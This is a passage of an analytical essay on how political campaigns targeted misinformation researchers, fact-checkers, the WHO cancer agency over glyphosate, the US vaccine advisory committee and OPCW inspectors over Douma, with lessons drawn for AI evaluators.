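| Links with a warning label | 21%, or about 1,000 |
| Links to posts no longer available | 13%, or about 630 |
| Links behind a warning screen | 1%, or about 50 |
| Links with no visible action | 65%, or about 3,100 |

The 22 million is more than 4,500 times the number of links checked and about 35,000 times the number that had disappeared. The number that had disappeared may itself overstate censorship, because the program could not tell whether the platform or the author had deleted a post. But the table may also understate what platforms did, because the program could not detect whether a platform had quietly shown a post to fewer people.

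A critic could reply that hiding one tweet by a famous account also affects its thousands of retweets. The Heritage Foundation's *Biden Administration Outsourcing Online Censorship of Conservatives* made a version of this argument, stating that the Partnership flagged more than 4,800 links that people shared more than 22 million times. But that total includes keyword matches, which don't belong in it. Removing them leaves about 7 million tweets, which still include tickets that never went to Twitter, posts that Twitter left alone and replies disputing the rumour. The Partnership published all these figures in 2021, so anyone repeating the claim in 2023 could have checked it.

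### Subpoenas, lawsuits and the end of the Observatory

Jordan chaired a new House subcommittee on the "weaponization" of the federal government, which demanded documents from the researchers and subpoenaed the Stanford Internet Observatory on the theory that its research was a form of censorship. Committee members and staff questioned Kate Starbird, who co-founded the University of Washington's centre, for four hours. In testimony that November, Shellenberger (2023) claimed that emails showed CISA had "created" the Partnership. This overstates CISA's role. By the Partnership's own account, CISA interns had the idea and the agency was consulted early, but the Observatory recruited the partners and private grants paid for most of the work.

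America First Legal, a group started by Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, brought a class action against the Observatory, DiResta, Starbird, Graphika and others. It alleged that they had conspired with the government in "mass surveillance and censorship" and used the 22 million figure in its announcement. Members of the Partnership's team, which included students, received threatening messages.

Demands for documents are costly even for people who have done nothing wrong. Clare Melford runs the Global Disinformation Index, a London non-profit that rated news sites for the risk of disinformation. She faced a congressional investigation from April 2023, and told Type Investigations that a subpoena for documents "can be financially crippling—and that's the point."

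The Observatory's founding director, Alex Stamos, left in November 2023. In June 2024, Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reported that Stanford had not renewed DiResta's contract and that others on the eight-person team had been told to look for jobs elsewhere. In a statement, the Observatory denied that Stanford had dismantled it because of outside pressure. It said its founding grants would soon run out and its work on child safety would continue under a new faculty leader. It also deplored the lawsuits and congressional investigations.

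The explanations are compatible, because a group that spends its time answering subpoenas will find it harder to replace a grant. In 2026 a federal judge attributed the loss of funding and leadership to the inquiry, the document demands and the private litigation together. But he was summarising a newspaper report as background to another case, and no court has tried the question.

Researchers also lost access to much of their data. InvestigateWest's *The University of Washington is trying to weather a storm of setbacks* reported that the Washington team could once download 100 million tweets a day, but only about 10,000 after Musk's company raised its prices. Politics was only one cause of such restrictions. Facebook had begun to limit access after a privacy scandal in 2018, and other companies realised that AI developers would pay for users' posts.

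### What the Supreme Court decided in *Murthy v. Missouri*

Missouri, Louisiana and several social media users sued federal officials for allegedly pushing platforms to suppress lawful posts. A district court in Louisiana found what it called "a far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign", and an appeals court largely agreed that officials had gone too far. In June 2024 the Supreme Court threw the case out by six votes to three.

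It did so because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case. Howe explained in *Justices side with Biden over government's influence on social media content moderation* that Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, saw no "concrete link" between what officials did and the restrictions the plaintiffs complained of. Showing that officials talked to Facebook and that Facebook later removed someone's post was not enough to establish standing.

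Barrett also wrote that many of the district court's findings "unfortunately appear to be clearly erroneous", especially its account of an "efficient report-and-censor relationship", according to Route Fifty's *Supreme Court rules that government can ask social media platforms to remove* (2024). Platforms had tightened some of their rules before the officials got involved, and they used their own judgment. The appeals court had been wrong to attribute every platform decision at least partly to the government.

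The justices did not decide whether any official had violated the First Amendment, or when government pressure on a company becomes coercion. Fritze and Fung reported that, in practice, officials could keep flagging posts. After the decision, the district court's findings were no longer a reliable basis for the censorship charge, but researchers cannot cite the decision as proof that no coercion took place.

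### Where the critics had a point

Officials did press platforms. Alito (2024), dissenting with two other justices in *Murthy v. Missouri*, objected to what the district court had described as a campaign by senior federal officials against Americans with disfavoured views on COVID-19. During the pandemic, platforms removed posts on disputed questions, including the virus's origin, sometimes with encouragement from parts of the government. Facebook and Twitter also restricted links to a 2020 story about a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter, which they suspected was misinformation but turned out to be true. The Partnership had no part in that decision, because claims about candidates and their families were outside its remit.

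The Partnership's own conduct is open to criticism too. RealClearInvestigations' *Documents Shed New Light on Feds' Collusion With Private Actors* (2023) used House records to show that the Partnership had flagged thousands of posts about subjects such as mail-in voting, much of it arguably protected speech. The researchers' own figures support the number of posts, and the claim about protected speech is probably right, because American law protects a great deal of false speech from government interference. A private platform may still remove such speech, but government bodies also filed tickets, so platforms could not easily tell a researcher's opinion from an official's request. The Partnership's assurance that CISA sent it no examples of misinformation does not cover other agencies, and a State Department office did file tickets.

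Researchers also sometimes acted as advocates. When a Twitter executive emailed Starbird about a new policy, she replied that it had not come fast enough. She was entitled to that opinion, but someone whose post Twitter had removed would have reason to doubt that her group was only studying the problem.

A clearer separation would have answered much of this criticism. The Partnership could have published its findings and left users and election officials to report posts, or at least refused tickets from federal agencies and political parties. This probably would not have satisfied the Foundation for Freedom Online, which also attacked Cat Park, an educational game that had no role in removing posts. The State Department had helped pay for the game, in which players spread propaganda against a park for cats and then learn to counter it. The Foundation claimed that the game trained young people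 to dismiss allegations of government corruption. In late 2024, Congress voted to end funding for the office behind the game, and the State Department closed the successor office the following April.

### Meta's break with fact-checkers

Professional fact-checkers had a more formal role than the Partnership. Under Meta's programme, independent organisations rated posts on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta decided what penalty followed. In January 2025, under the title "More Speech and Fewer Mistakes", Meta announced that it was replacing the fact-checkers in the United States with Community Notes, which users write, and relaxing some of its rules on speech. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they created.

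Zuckerberg had other reasons to please the incoming president. In the same video he promised to "work with President Trump" against foreign governments pushing American companies to censor more. Meta also paid to settle a lawsuit Trump had brought over the suspension of his accounts. This doesn't show that the complaint of bias was insincere or false, but it makes Meta's decision weak evidence of bias.

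Bias is hard to measure because fact-checkers choose which claims to examine. If one party's supporters spread more false claims, both a fair checker and one biased against them will rule against them more often. *The Long Fuse* offers some evidence that the parties differed in 2020. Right-leaning accounts received more retweets than left-leaning ones in 129 of the 153 incidents, and 17.8 million retweets overall compared with 1.9 million. But the researchers had chosen the incidents and acknowledged that their tickets reflected the biases of the people who could file them, so someone who already suspects the researchers has no reason to accept that comparison.

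A better test is whether fact-checkers gave similar attention to false claims from each side. The Partnership found that tickets involving only left-leaning accounts were as likely to link to a fact-check as those involving only right-leaning accounts. This is evidence against the charge that fact-checkers ignored the left, but it covers only one election and does not show whether their verdicts were fair. Testing that would require asking people from both parties to judge the same claims without knowing who had made them.

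### The visa bans

In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions for foreign officials who censored Americans. *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, describes how the policy grew. In December an internal cable instructed consular staff to check whether applicants for H-1B visas, which technology companies often use, had worked in fact-checking or content moderation. If an applicant had, staff were to seek a finding that the applicant was ineligible.

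Early that month the European Commission fined X about $140 million for breaking transparency rules. On December 23 Rubio barred five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of organising to make American platforms suppress opinions they opposed. One was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had sent Musk a letter warning of penalties under European law. The other four worked for non-profits. Melford was barred over her organisation's ratings of news sites. Imran Ahmed runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which studies online abuse and urges advertisers and platforms to act on it. Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg work for HateAid, which helps victims of online abuse in Germany.

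Breton had held public office and threatened a company with penalties, so the charge of coercion at least fits what he did. The other four could only publish, campaign or help people use their legal rights. A former State Department official told Type Investigations that Vice President JD Vance had requested an earlier search for European censorship, and that it found fewer than ten removals from X, all connected with investigations into violent extremism. Vance has denied ordering such a report.

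Ahmed, a lawful permanent resident of the United States, faced deportation, but on December 25 his lawyers obtained an order against his detention. In July 2026 the district court suspended the whole policy while a lawsuit against it continued, finding that the policy probably punished people for their viewpoint. The Knight First Amendment Institute, whose lawyers helped bring the case, said the researchers still needed permanent relief. Some of them may not get it, because in a separate sanctions case at the D.C. Circuit (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas argued in June that the First Amendment does not protect what foreigners say abroad. If other judges agree, the government will find it easier to defend bans on people who live in Europe than on researchers already in the United States.

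The campaign's promoters have meanwhile gained influence. Benz became a special government employee at what remains of the US aid agency USAID, which he had long accused of financing censorship. His Foundation for Freedom Online has also found new targets. Its September 2026 report, *The Emerging AI Safety Blob*, likened AI safety groups to the early "censorship industry".

### Why some groups lasted longer than others

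The University of Washington's centre faced the same House inquiry and class action as the Stanford Internet Observatory, but it still had about 30 people tracking election rumours in autumn 2024. This may be partly because professors led the Washington centre, and their jobs did not end when a grant did. The public faces of Stanford's work were a director from the technology industry and a research manager on a contract. A university can protect researchers only if it chooses to keep them, so an AI evaluator hosted by a university would be wise to settle the length of its contracts before a dispute begins.

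Funding probably mattered as well. In 2021 the Observatory named two foundations as its operational funders, while the Washington centre listed several foundations, Microsoft and federal research agencies. Having several funders makes it easier to survive losing one, but each also gives critics another connection to attack. The Partnership's operations had run mainly on philanthropic money, and the National Science Foundation's $3 million grant for related research came nine months after the election, but Heritage alleged that grants from two federal departments had paid for the Partnership. Government money also proved unreliable when the second Trump administration cancelled millions of dollars of support for misinformation research.

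Legal help made the quickest difference. Ahmed had a court order within two days of Rubio's announcement. The coalition that won the July ruling has about 500 members in 47 countries, so no researcher had to challenge the State Department alone. Insurance that pays for lawyers would help a small evaluator facing a subpoena, though staff would still spend months searching their email.

To join Meta's programme, fact-checkers needed certification from the International Fact-Checking Network, whose public code of principles requires members to be non-partisan, disclose their funding and methods, and correct their mistakes openly. Critics can test a complaint against such a code, and an honest fact-checker can use it to answer one. It did not protect the fact-checkers' contracts, because Meta could end the programme without showing that anyone had broken the code.

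## Scientific panels: the WHO cancer agency and US vaccine advisers

In a 1969 memo, someone at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson proposed advertisements to answer the evidence that smoking causes disease. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* quotes the memo's best-known line, "Doubt is our product", and its reasoning that doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind and a way of "establishing a controversy". The industry had worked this way for years. *Conspiring to Fight Science* recounts that the heads of nearly every large American cigarette company met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and agreed to fight the research through public relations. They didn't have to prove that cigarettes were safe, because smokers who thought the experts still disagreed had a reason to keep smoking, and legislators had a reason to wait.

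Governments often ask a panel of scientists to review the studies on a disputed question and give one verdict. This makes the panel a convenient target, because an opponent who discredits it doesn't have to address each study.

### The glyphosate finding

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, invites outside scientists to judge whether particular substances cause cancer. In March 2015 it gathered 17 of them to consider glyphosate, the weedkiller that Monsanto sold as Roundup. They classified it in Group 2A, "probably carcinogenic to humans". According to IARC (2016), the agency's own staff took no part in the verdict. Monsanto and a European pesticide association sent observers, who could follow the scientific discussions and read all the meeting documents.

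A great deal of money depended on the answer. According to *The politics of glyphosate regulation*, world use of glyphosate had grown from 51 million kilograms in 1995 to 747 million in 2014, largely because Monsanto also sold crops that could survive it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and Monsanto had already argued over the question in the 1980s, when a study in mice gave ambiguous results, and the company persuaded the agency to stop asking for the study to be repeated.

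IARC's experts found limited evidence that glyphosate causes cancer in people. Some studies had linked it with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer, but chance or bias could have produced the link. The experts found sufficient evidence that it causes cancer in laboratory animals and strong evidence that it can damage DNA.

### Hazard and risk

A cancer hazard is anything that can cause cancer under some circumstances. Risk is the chance that it will do so at a given level of exposure. IARC judges hazards, while a regulator usually has to decide whether people can use a product safely, which depends on the risk.

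Suppose a weedkiller raises the lifetime chance of one cancer from 20 in 1,000 to 28 in 1,000 among workers who spray it for decades, and by less than one in a million among people who eat the crops. IARC would be right to list it as a cause of cancer, and a regulator could also reasonably approve it, require gloves for the workers and tell shoppers not to worry. IARC's groups also rank the strength of the evidence, not the size of the danger. Processed meat and tobacco smoke are both in Group 1, though smoking kills far more people.

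This explains how two WHO panels could appear to contradict each other. A year after IARC's verdict, a joint panel of the WHO and the UN's food agency concluded that glyphosate in food was unlikely to cause cancer in people. Both panels may be right, since the second assessed only exposure through food.

Part of the disagreement is real, however. The EPA's conclusion that glyphosate is "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans" is a judgement about hazard, as is the European Chemicals Agency's decision not to classify it as a carcinogen. Both conflict with IARC's verdict, mainly because the bodies weighed different evidence. IARC uses only public studies, whereas regulators also receive unpublished tests from manufacturers. IARC also gave weight to studies of the mixtures farmers spray, while regulators concentrated on glyphosate itself. A good argument for IARC's rule is that outsiders can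 check the studies, but the rule also excludes a lot of data from tests run to official standards. Someone could side with the regulators on these grounds without thinking that IARC had acted improperly.

### What Monsanto planned before the verdict

Monsanto had prepared its response before the panel met. Lawsuits later forced the company to release internal documents, including *Glyphosate Key Points Following IARC Decision* (2015), a draft dated February 12, which was 19 days before the meeting began. The draft already contained the sentence "We disagree with the decision made by IARC." It also describes an "orchestrated outcry" to follow if IARC put glyphosate in Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic", one step milder than the verdict IARC reached. Industry associations and "credible third parties" would lead the outcry, with Monsanto in a secondary role.

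A second draft from the same month, *Preparedness and Engagement Plan for IARC Carcinogen Rating of Glyphosate* (2015), set out Monsanto's aims, which were to protect Roundup's reputation and its "FTO", or freedom to operate, and to "provide cover" for regulators so that they could keep approving the product. Monsanto also planned to support three new scientific papers and listed IARC's panellists among the people it hoped to reach.

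Companies routinely prepare for bad news, and Monsanto may well have believed what it planned to tell people, since the studies IARC would review were already public and the company could point to four decades of favourable decisions by regulators. Plaintiffs' lawyers published many of the documents and had an incentive to choose damaging ones, but the drafts are in the company's own words. They show that Monsanto's staff had decided to reject an adverse verdict before they could know the reasons for it, so no explanation from IARC was likely to satisfy them. Using third parties would also make the critics look more numerous than they were, since a farmer could hear the company's objection from a trade association, a professor and a newspaper column.

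According to IARC, Monsanto responded to the finding by calling it "junk science", asking the WHO to retract it, privately lobbying the EPA to reject it and assembling its own expert panel.

### The inquiries into IARC

*The disinformation playbook*, an article on how companies interfere with science, describes how Monsanto used open-records laws to demand documents from scientists on the panel and worked with members of Congress who threatened to cut American funding for IARC. In February 2018 the Republican-controlled House science committee held a hearing on the agency. The committee's Democratic staff responded with a report, *Spinning Science & Silencing Scientists* (2018), which accused the chemical industry of ghostwriting papers, setting up front groups and trying to silence researchers. The staff were as partisan as the people who called the hearing, but they relied heavily on Monsanto's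 own files, which readers can look up.

In October 2017 Reuters reported that IARC had "edited out" a draft's findings that glyphosate did not cause cancer. IARC (2017) rejected the story, saying that most of the changes concerned a 2015 review of animal studies by the toxicologist Helmut Greim and three co-authors, one of them a Monsanto employee. The panel had decided that the review gave too little data for anyone to check its conclusions. IARC also defended keeping drafts confidential, as scientific committees usually do, and pointed out that Monsanto's observer had seen them.

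This explanation is reasonable, but the public could not confirm it. Experts need to be able to change their minds in private, but a reader who sees only that someone deleted a reassuring sentence will want to know why. IARC could have kept the discussion private and still published a short note on each major change.

A stronger complaint was that IARC's review had left out relevant data. Aaron Blair, who chaired the panel, knew of unpublished results from a large study of American pesticide users that found no link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma. He later testified that the results would have made a "probably carcinogenic" verdict less likely. IARC had not considered them because its rules exclude unpublished work. A journal published the results, which covered more than 50,000 people, in November 2017. The campaign group GMWatch, in *"Monsanto Papers" show chummy undisclosed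 relationship between Kelland and Monsanto lobbyist*, found that a Monsanto official had sent material about the missing data to the Reuters reporter who broke the story, and that her article did not name the company as a source. Readers should have known where the story came from, but the missing data mattered regardless. IARC could answer the complaint by reviewing glyphosate again with the published results included.

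Each side also accused the other of conflicts of interest. Christopher Portier, an American statistician, attended the 2015 meeting as an "invited specialist", a role IARC gives to experts whose outside ties bar them from voting. He worked part-time for an environmental campaign group, and soon after the verdict he agreed to advise lawyers with claims against Monsanto. The timing looks bad, and critics have cited it ever since. But it is only weak evidence against the finding, because Portier had no vote and would have had to persuade all 17 people who did.

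In 2019, IARC revised its rules so that panels would search for and assess studies more systematically, examine more closely how well each study measured exposure, and follow clearer steps when combining evidence from people, animals and cells. The new rules also explain the difference between hazard and risk at more length. IARC kept its focus on hazard and its preference for public evidence. The revision answered some complaints about method, but changes to method could not satisfy a company that objected to the verdict.

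### Ghostwriting and the retraction

The most damaging revelation about Monsanto concerned a 2000 review by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, which concluded that Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans". Other researchers cited it more than 600 times. In 2017, the released emails showed a Monsanto executive proposing to produce another paper cheaply "by us doing the writing" while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names". He added that the company had handled the 2000 review this way. According to KQED, the emails also showed Monsanto recruiting outside scientists to co-author reports defending glyphosate.

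The journal took no action on the paper for eight years. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) reports that Martin van den Berg, an editor of the journal, said nobody had raised the matter with him until two researchers, Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, formally requested a retraction in July 2025. The journal investigated within a month. Van den Berg's retraction notice cited the hidden contribution of Monsanto employees and the authors' reliance on the company's unpublished studies when others existed. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, replied that the acknowledgements had thanked Monsanto's scientists for their contributions. The acknowledgements did thank them, but thanking someone for "discussions" does not tell readers that they wrote the text. Williams's college had earlier found no evidence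 that he broke its policy on ghostwriting.

Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) reported that Taylor & Francis was examining Greim's 2015 review and a 2013 paper by Larry Kier and David Kirkland. Kirkland denies that anyone ghostwrote the 2013 paper, and one of Greim's co-authors stands by the review. The EPA has cited both papers. In June 2026 Mother Jones obtained an EPA memo about a 2013 paper, apparently Kier and Kirkland's. According to SEJ's summary, *EPA Relied on Roundup Study After Learning Monsanto Was a “Ghost Writer”* (2026), the EPA had known for nearly ten years that Monsanto was behind the paper and kept relying on it without telling the public.

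Bayer called the allegations absurd and blamed "the litigation industry", including "a paid plaintiff expert". That is partly fair, because Jason MacLean, who joined Kaurov and Oreskes in requesting the new retractions, has testified for people suing the company. His fees are a good reason to check his claims against the emails, which are public.

Sixty-six researchers have asked the journal to restore the 2000 review. *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, published in July 2026, argues that later reviewers who had all the data, including the studies Williams left out, reached much the same conclusion. A ghostwritten paper can be correct, and the retraction does not show that glyphosate causes cancer. But one of the later reviews it cites, Greim's, is under investigation, and Williams himself led another, published in 2016. Three of Williams's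 papers on glyphosate needed long corrections in 2018 because the authors had not fully disclosed their ties to Monsanto. The regulators' own assessments support the argument better, although the EPA's cites some of the disputed papers.

Monsanto had accused IARC of bad science while hiding its own role in research that supported the opposite conclusion. If the company had put its employees' names on the 2000 review, readers could have discounted it a little and still learned from it. Because the company hid their involvement, readers couldn't tell how many other reassuring papers had hidden authors, which left even the honest papers in doubt.

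### What the Supreme Court decided about Roundup

IARC's finding helped start thousands of American lawsuits from people who blamed Roundup for their cancer. A Missouri jury awarded $1.25 million to John Durnell, who had used Roundup for about 20 years, because it found that the label should have warned him. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against him 7–2.

Hjelmaas explains the Supreme Court's reasoning in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*. Federal law forbids states to impose labelling requirements that differ from the federal ones. The EPA had approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning, and Monsanto could not change the label without permission. A state jury that punished the company for omitting a warning was therefore adding its own requirement. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, objected that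 the real federal requirement is the ban on misleading labels, and that the EPA's approval does not conclusively show that a label complies with it.

The justices did not decide whether glyphosate causes cancer or whether IARC had judged it well. But their ruling makes the EPA's judgment more important, because juries can no longer contradict it under the main claim that plaintiffs had used. It is therefore also more important to know who wrote the papers the EPA read.

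By November 2026, the EPA was also under pressure from inside the government. SEJ's *RFK Jr. Ally Says New Glyphosate Study 'Backs EPA Into A Corner'* (2026) reported that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and an ally were trying to force the agency to regulate glyphosate, which President Trump had gone out of his way to protect. Kennedy was one of the lawyers for a groundskeeper who won a large verdict against Monsanto in 2018.

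### The dismissal of the vaccine advisers

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) is a panel of outside experts that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should get which vaccines. Its recommendations affect which vaccines insurers must pay for. Kennedy had campaigned against vaccines for years. According to KFF, a health-policy research group, he had also long complained that such committees had conflicts of interest and lacked transparency. On June 9, 2025, he dismissed all 17 members of ACIP.

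He argued that only replacing every member could restore public confidence in vaccine science. He also gave the more political reason that the Trump administration could not otherwise have appointed a majority of the committee until 2028. The president had signed an order on "gold standard science" the month before. The American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute, observed that the order's principles closely matched those already in the federal law on advisory committees, and warned that the government could lose highly specialised expertise.

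Kennedy's main evidence was a 97% figure. He told senators that 97% of ACIP members had conflicts, and when he announced the dismissals, he alleged that 97% had left things out of their disclosure forms. The Dispatch and Think Global Health both trace the figure to a 2009 report by the health department's inspector general, who had examined forms from 2007 for more than a dozen CDC committees. The 97% was the share of forms with something missing, such as an unanswered question, which may hide a conflict but doesn't show that one exists.

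The inspector general had found a real problem, though. CDC officials had failed to spot or resolve possible conflicts for nearly two-thirds of the committee members whose forms he checked. In a 2000 report on a single vaccine, a Republican-led House committee had also criticised ACIP members' ties to companies. Democrats on the House committee replied that the advisers had followed the disclosure rules of the time, but those rules may have been too weak for that answer to reassure many people.

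### How common the conflicts were

*Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees* (Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie, 2025), a study in the medical journal JAMA, examined the financial ties that members reported at 99 ACIP voting meetings from 2000 to 2024. The share of voting members with a tie, averaged across each year's meetings, fell from 42.8% in 2000 to 5.0% in 2024.

| Share of ACIP's voting members at an average meeting | 2000–2007 | 2008–2015 | 2016–2024 |
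|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported conflict | 27.8% | 13.1% | 6.2% |
| Research funding | 17.1% | 12.6% | 4.9% |
| Consulting | 5.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Stock, royalties or ownership | 4.4% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Stood aside from a vote or discussion | 0.3% | 0.9% | 2.1% |

About 14 members voted at a typical recent meeting, so 6.2% amounts to less than one person. In the early years, some members' ties were consulting fees or stock, but by 2016 most of the remaining ties were research grants, often for running vaccine trials. A grant can still bias a researcher who hopes for another one, but it is hard to find people who know vaccine trials well and have never taken part in one.

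The study counts only what members reported, so it would miss anyone who hid a payment, and it leaves out friendships and career hopes. Its numbers are also higher because the records include past ties as well as current ones, and perhaps because the definition of a conflict broadened over time. Peter Lurie, a co-author, is a former official of the Food and Drug Administration, whose vaccine committee the study also covers. The underlying records are public, so anyone who discounts his view for that reason can check them. Kennedy's own department had put ACIP members' disclosures online in March 2025, three months before the dismissals.

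Lurie said that Kennedy was right that conflicts of interest matter but wrong that they were common on these committees, in a university press release that CIDRAP quoted in *Despite RFK Jr claims, conflicts of interest among federal vaccine advisers*. The charge would have been fair in 2000 but was badly out of date by 2025, and Kennedy, as secretary, had the means to know that.

Kennedy's response also went further than the alleged conflicts of interest justified. If one member at a typical meeting had a tie to a vaccine maker, he could have removed that member or tightened the recusal rule. Instead, he dismissed every member, including those with no reported ties. He also did not hold their successors to the same standard. Two of his first appointees, Robert Malone and Martin Kulldorff, had worked as paid experts for people suing the vaccine maker Merck. Kennedy himself had held a financial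 interest in lawsuits over one of Merck's vaccines, which he told senators he would pass to an adult son.

### The new panel in court

Kennedy's appointees voted to weaken the recommendations on hepatitis B vaccines for newborns and on COVID-19 shots. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommends for children. Senate Democrats opened an investigation. In a letter quoted in Fierce Pharma's *Conflicts of interest at CDC's ACIP were at 'historic low'*, they accused Kennedy of giving a platform to "conspiracy theorists".

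The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On March 16, federal judge Brian Murphy blocked 13 of the appointees from serving, suspended the January cuts and set aside the new panel's votes. Federal law requires advisory committees to be balanced, and Murphy found that Kennedy had ignored this and chosen "distinctly unqualified" people (Raymond, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, 2026). The ruling was a preliminary injunction (Techdirt, *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS*, 2026), so it holds only while the case continues.

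The government appealed against the block on its appointees, but not against the parts of the order on the vaccine schedule and the votes. At a hearing on October 6, David Barron, the chief judge of the appeals court, complained that Murphy had not explained what authorised him to block the appointees. The government's lawyer argued that the order had left the committee unable to meet, because a court might block any new members too.

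Although the medical groups had won almost everything they asked for, the country still had no working vaccine panel. ACIP had cancelled two meetings since March and was likely to cancel a third, so it issued no new advice, including on flu shots. Murphy's order did not bring back the 17 dismissed members, and a court cannot easily rebuild a committee that both sides will trust, even though it can quickly undo the committee's votes.

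Polls show no sign that the dismissals at ACIP restored public confidence as promised. KFF found that 63% of Americans trusted the CDC at least a fair amount for reliable vaccine information in September 2023, compared with 57% in July 2025, a month after the dismissals, and 50% that September. Democrats, who had trusted the agency most, accounted for much of the decline. Trust had been falling before Kennedy took office, and the White House dismissed the CDC's director in August 2025, so nobody can say how much of the drop the change at ACIP caused.

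### Why one panel kept its verdict

Monsanto had more money than Kennedy and campaigned for longer, but it could not appoint IARC's experts. IARC answers to a council of member countries, so no single government could replace the panel. American politicians could threaten a share of IARC's budget, and the pesticide industry's association sought meetings about the glyphosate verdict, which led IARC to write a briefing defending itself to the council. IARC also recruits new experts for each review and disbands the panel afterwards, so there was nobody left to dismiss. The 2015 verdict stands until IARC asks another group to review the evidence again.

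ACIP was much easier to take over. One official, Kennedy, chose its members and could dismiss them all in a day for a reason his own department's records contradicted. The law requiring balanced committees eventually restrained him, but only after nine months, during which the new members voted on vaccines for newborns. If members had served fixed terms and a minister could remove them only for proven fault, Kennedy would have had to make his case against each one separately. Government AI testers face a similar danger, since political officials have already removed a director of the US testing centre.

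IARC kept its experts but did not gain much influence over regulators. The EPA and its counterparts in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union still consider glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer. Their position partly reflects honest disagreement and may partly reflect papers that Monsanto helped to write. By contrast, ACIP's advice carried great weight because the CDC normally adopted it, which made control of the committee valuable.

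ACIP was better placed than IARC to answer the charge of bias because its members had filed disclosures for decades. Three researchers could therefore compare Kennedy's claim with the records, and they published the result ten weeks after the dismissals. IARC had good answers about its deleted passages, but they depended on drafts it would not release. Disclosure also helps opponents, who can turn a list of every grant into a list of accusations. The 97% figure came from this kind of disclosure paperwork. Experiments have found that an alleged conflict of interest can discredit a scientific claim about as much as an attack on its evidence. An AI evaluator that publishes its staff's ties should therefore also publish the totals and note who stood aside from which judgement, before a critic publishes wrong totals.

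AI evaluators face the same dispute over hazard and risk. A test showing that a model can help someone build a weapon has identified a hazard. The risk that someone will get that help depends on the model's safeguards, who can use it and what else they would need. A company that replies "our product is safe in practice" may be disputing a claim the evaluator never made, and headlines that change "can" to "will" make that reply easier. IARC spent years after its verdict explaining the distinction to an audience that had already heard from Monsanto. AI evaluators can explain it from the start, in the first paragraph of their reports.

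## Chemical weapons inspectors and the Douma report

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that countries obey the 1993 treaty banning such weapons. Like many AI evaluators, it cannot publish all its evidence, because this could endanger witnesses or break promises to governments. Syria and Russia campaigned against its finding that someone had used chlorine in the Syrian town of Douma, and their best material came from two of the OPCW's own inspectors.

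### How the OPCW handles evidence

When inspectors take a sample, they seal it and start a chain of custody, a written record of everyone who holds it afterwards. The treaty requires at least two outside laboratories to analyse samples that leave the site, so staff split the material and send a portion to each. These laboratories must be "designated", meaning that they have passed the OPCW's proficiency tests (OPCW, 2023). Staff also send control samples containing known chemicals to check that the laboratories report them correctly.

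The public sees little of the OPCW's investigations. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) describes three levels of secrecy, the highest being "Highly Protected", and secrecy agreements that bind inspectors even after they leave. Witnesses and the outside experts the OPCW consults stay anonymous.

Secrecy makes a sound procedure easy to misrepresent. In April 2018, after someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in England, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, read out part of a confidential laboratory report that mentioned traces of BZ, an incapacitating chemical. He suggested that BZ, rather than the nerve agent Novichok, had poisoned them. A few days later the OPCW explained that the BZ came from a control sample, according to Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal's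 ruling proves them right* (2026). By then, people unfamiliar with control samples had reason to think the OPCW was hiding something.

### The attack, the report and the leak

On the evening of April 7, 2018, Syrian government forces were bombarding Douma, the last rebel-held part of eastern Ghouta, near Damascus. Dozens of people died in an apartment block with a yellow gas cylinder on its roof. A second cylinder lay on a bed in an empty building nearby. A week later the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites in response, before OPCW inspectors had seen either building. The OPCW's fact-finding team reached the apartment block on April 21, where military police from Russia, the Syrian government's main ally, controlled security.

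The team had to establish whether anyone had used a chemical weapon, but had no authority to say who had used it. Brendan Whelan, a chemist on the team, wrote most of a first draft of more than 100 pages. His managers published a 34-page interim report in July 2018 and held back the rest for further analysis. Whelan agreed to that version in writing, according to the OPCW, and left in August. The final report, issued on March 1, 2019, found "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, probably chlorine gas. Russia rejected the report and said rescue volunteers had staged the attack, as The National's *Chlorine used in attack on Syria's Douma* reported.

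In May 2019 the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, whose members disputed the case against the Syrian government, published a leaked study by Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer. Henderson thought the cylinders were more likely to have been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. That October Whelan, using the name "Alex", presented his own evidence to a sympathetic panel in Brussels. WikiLeaks released internal documents in batches over the following weeks.

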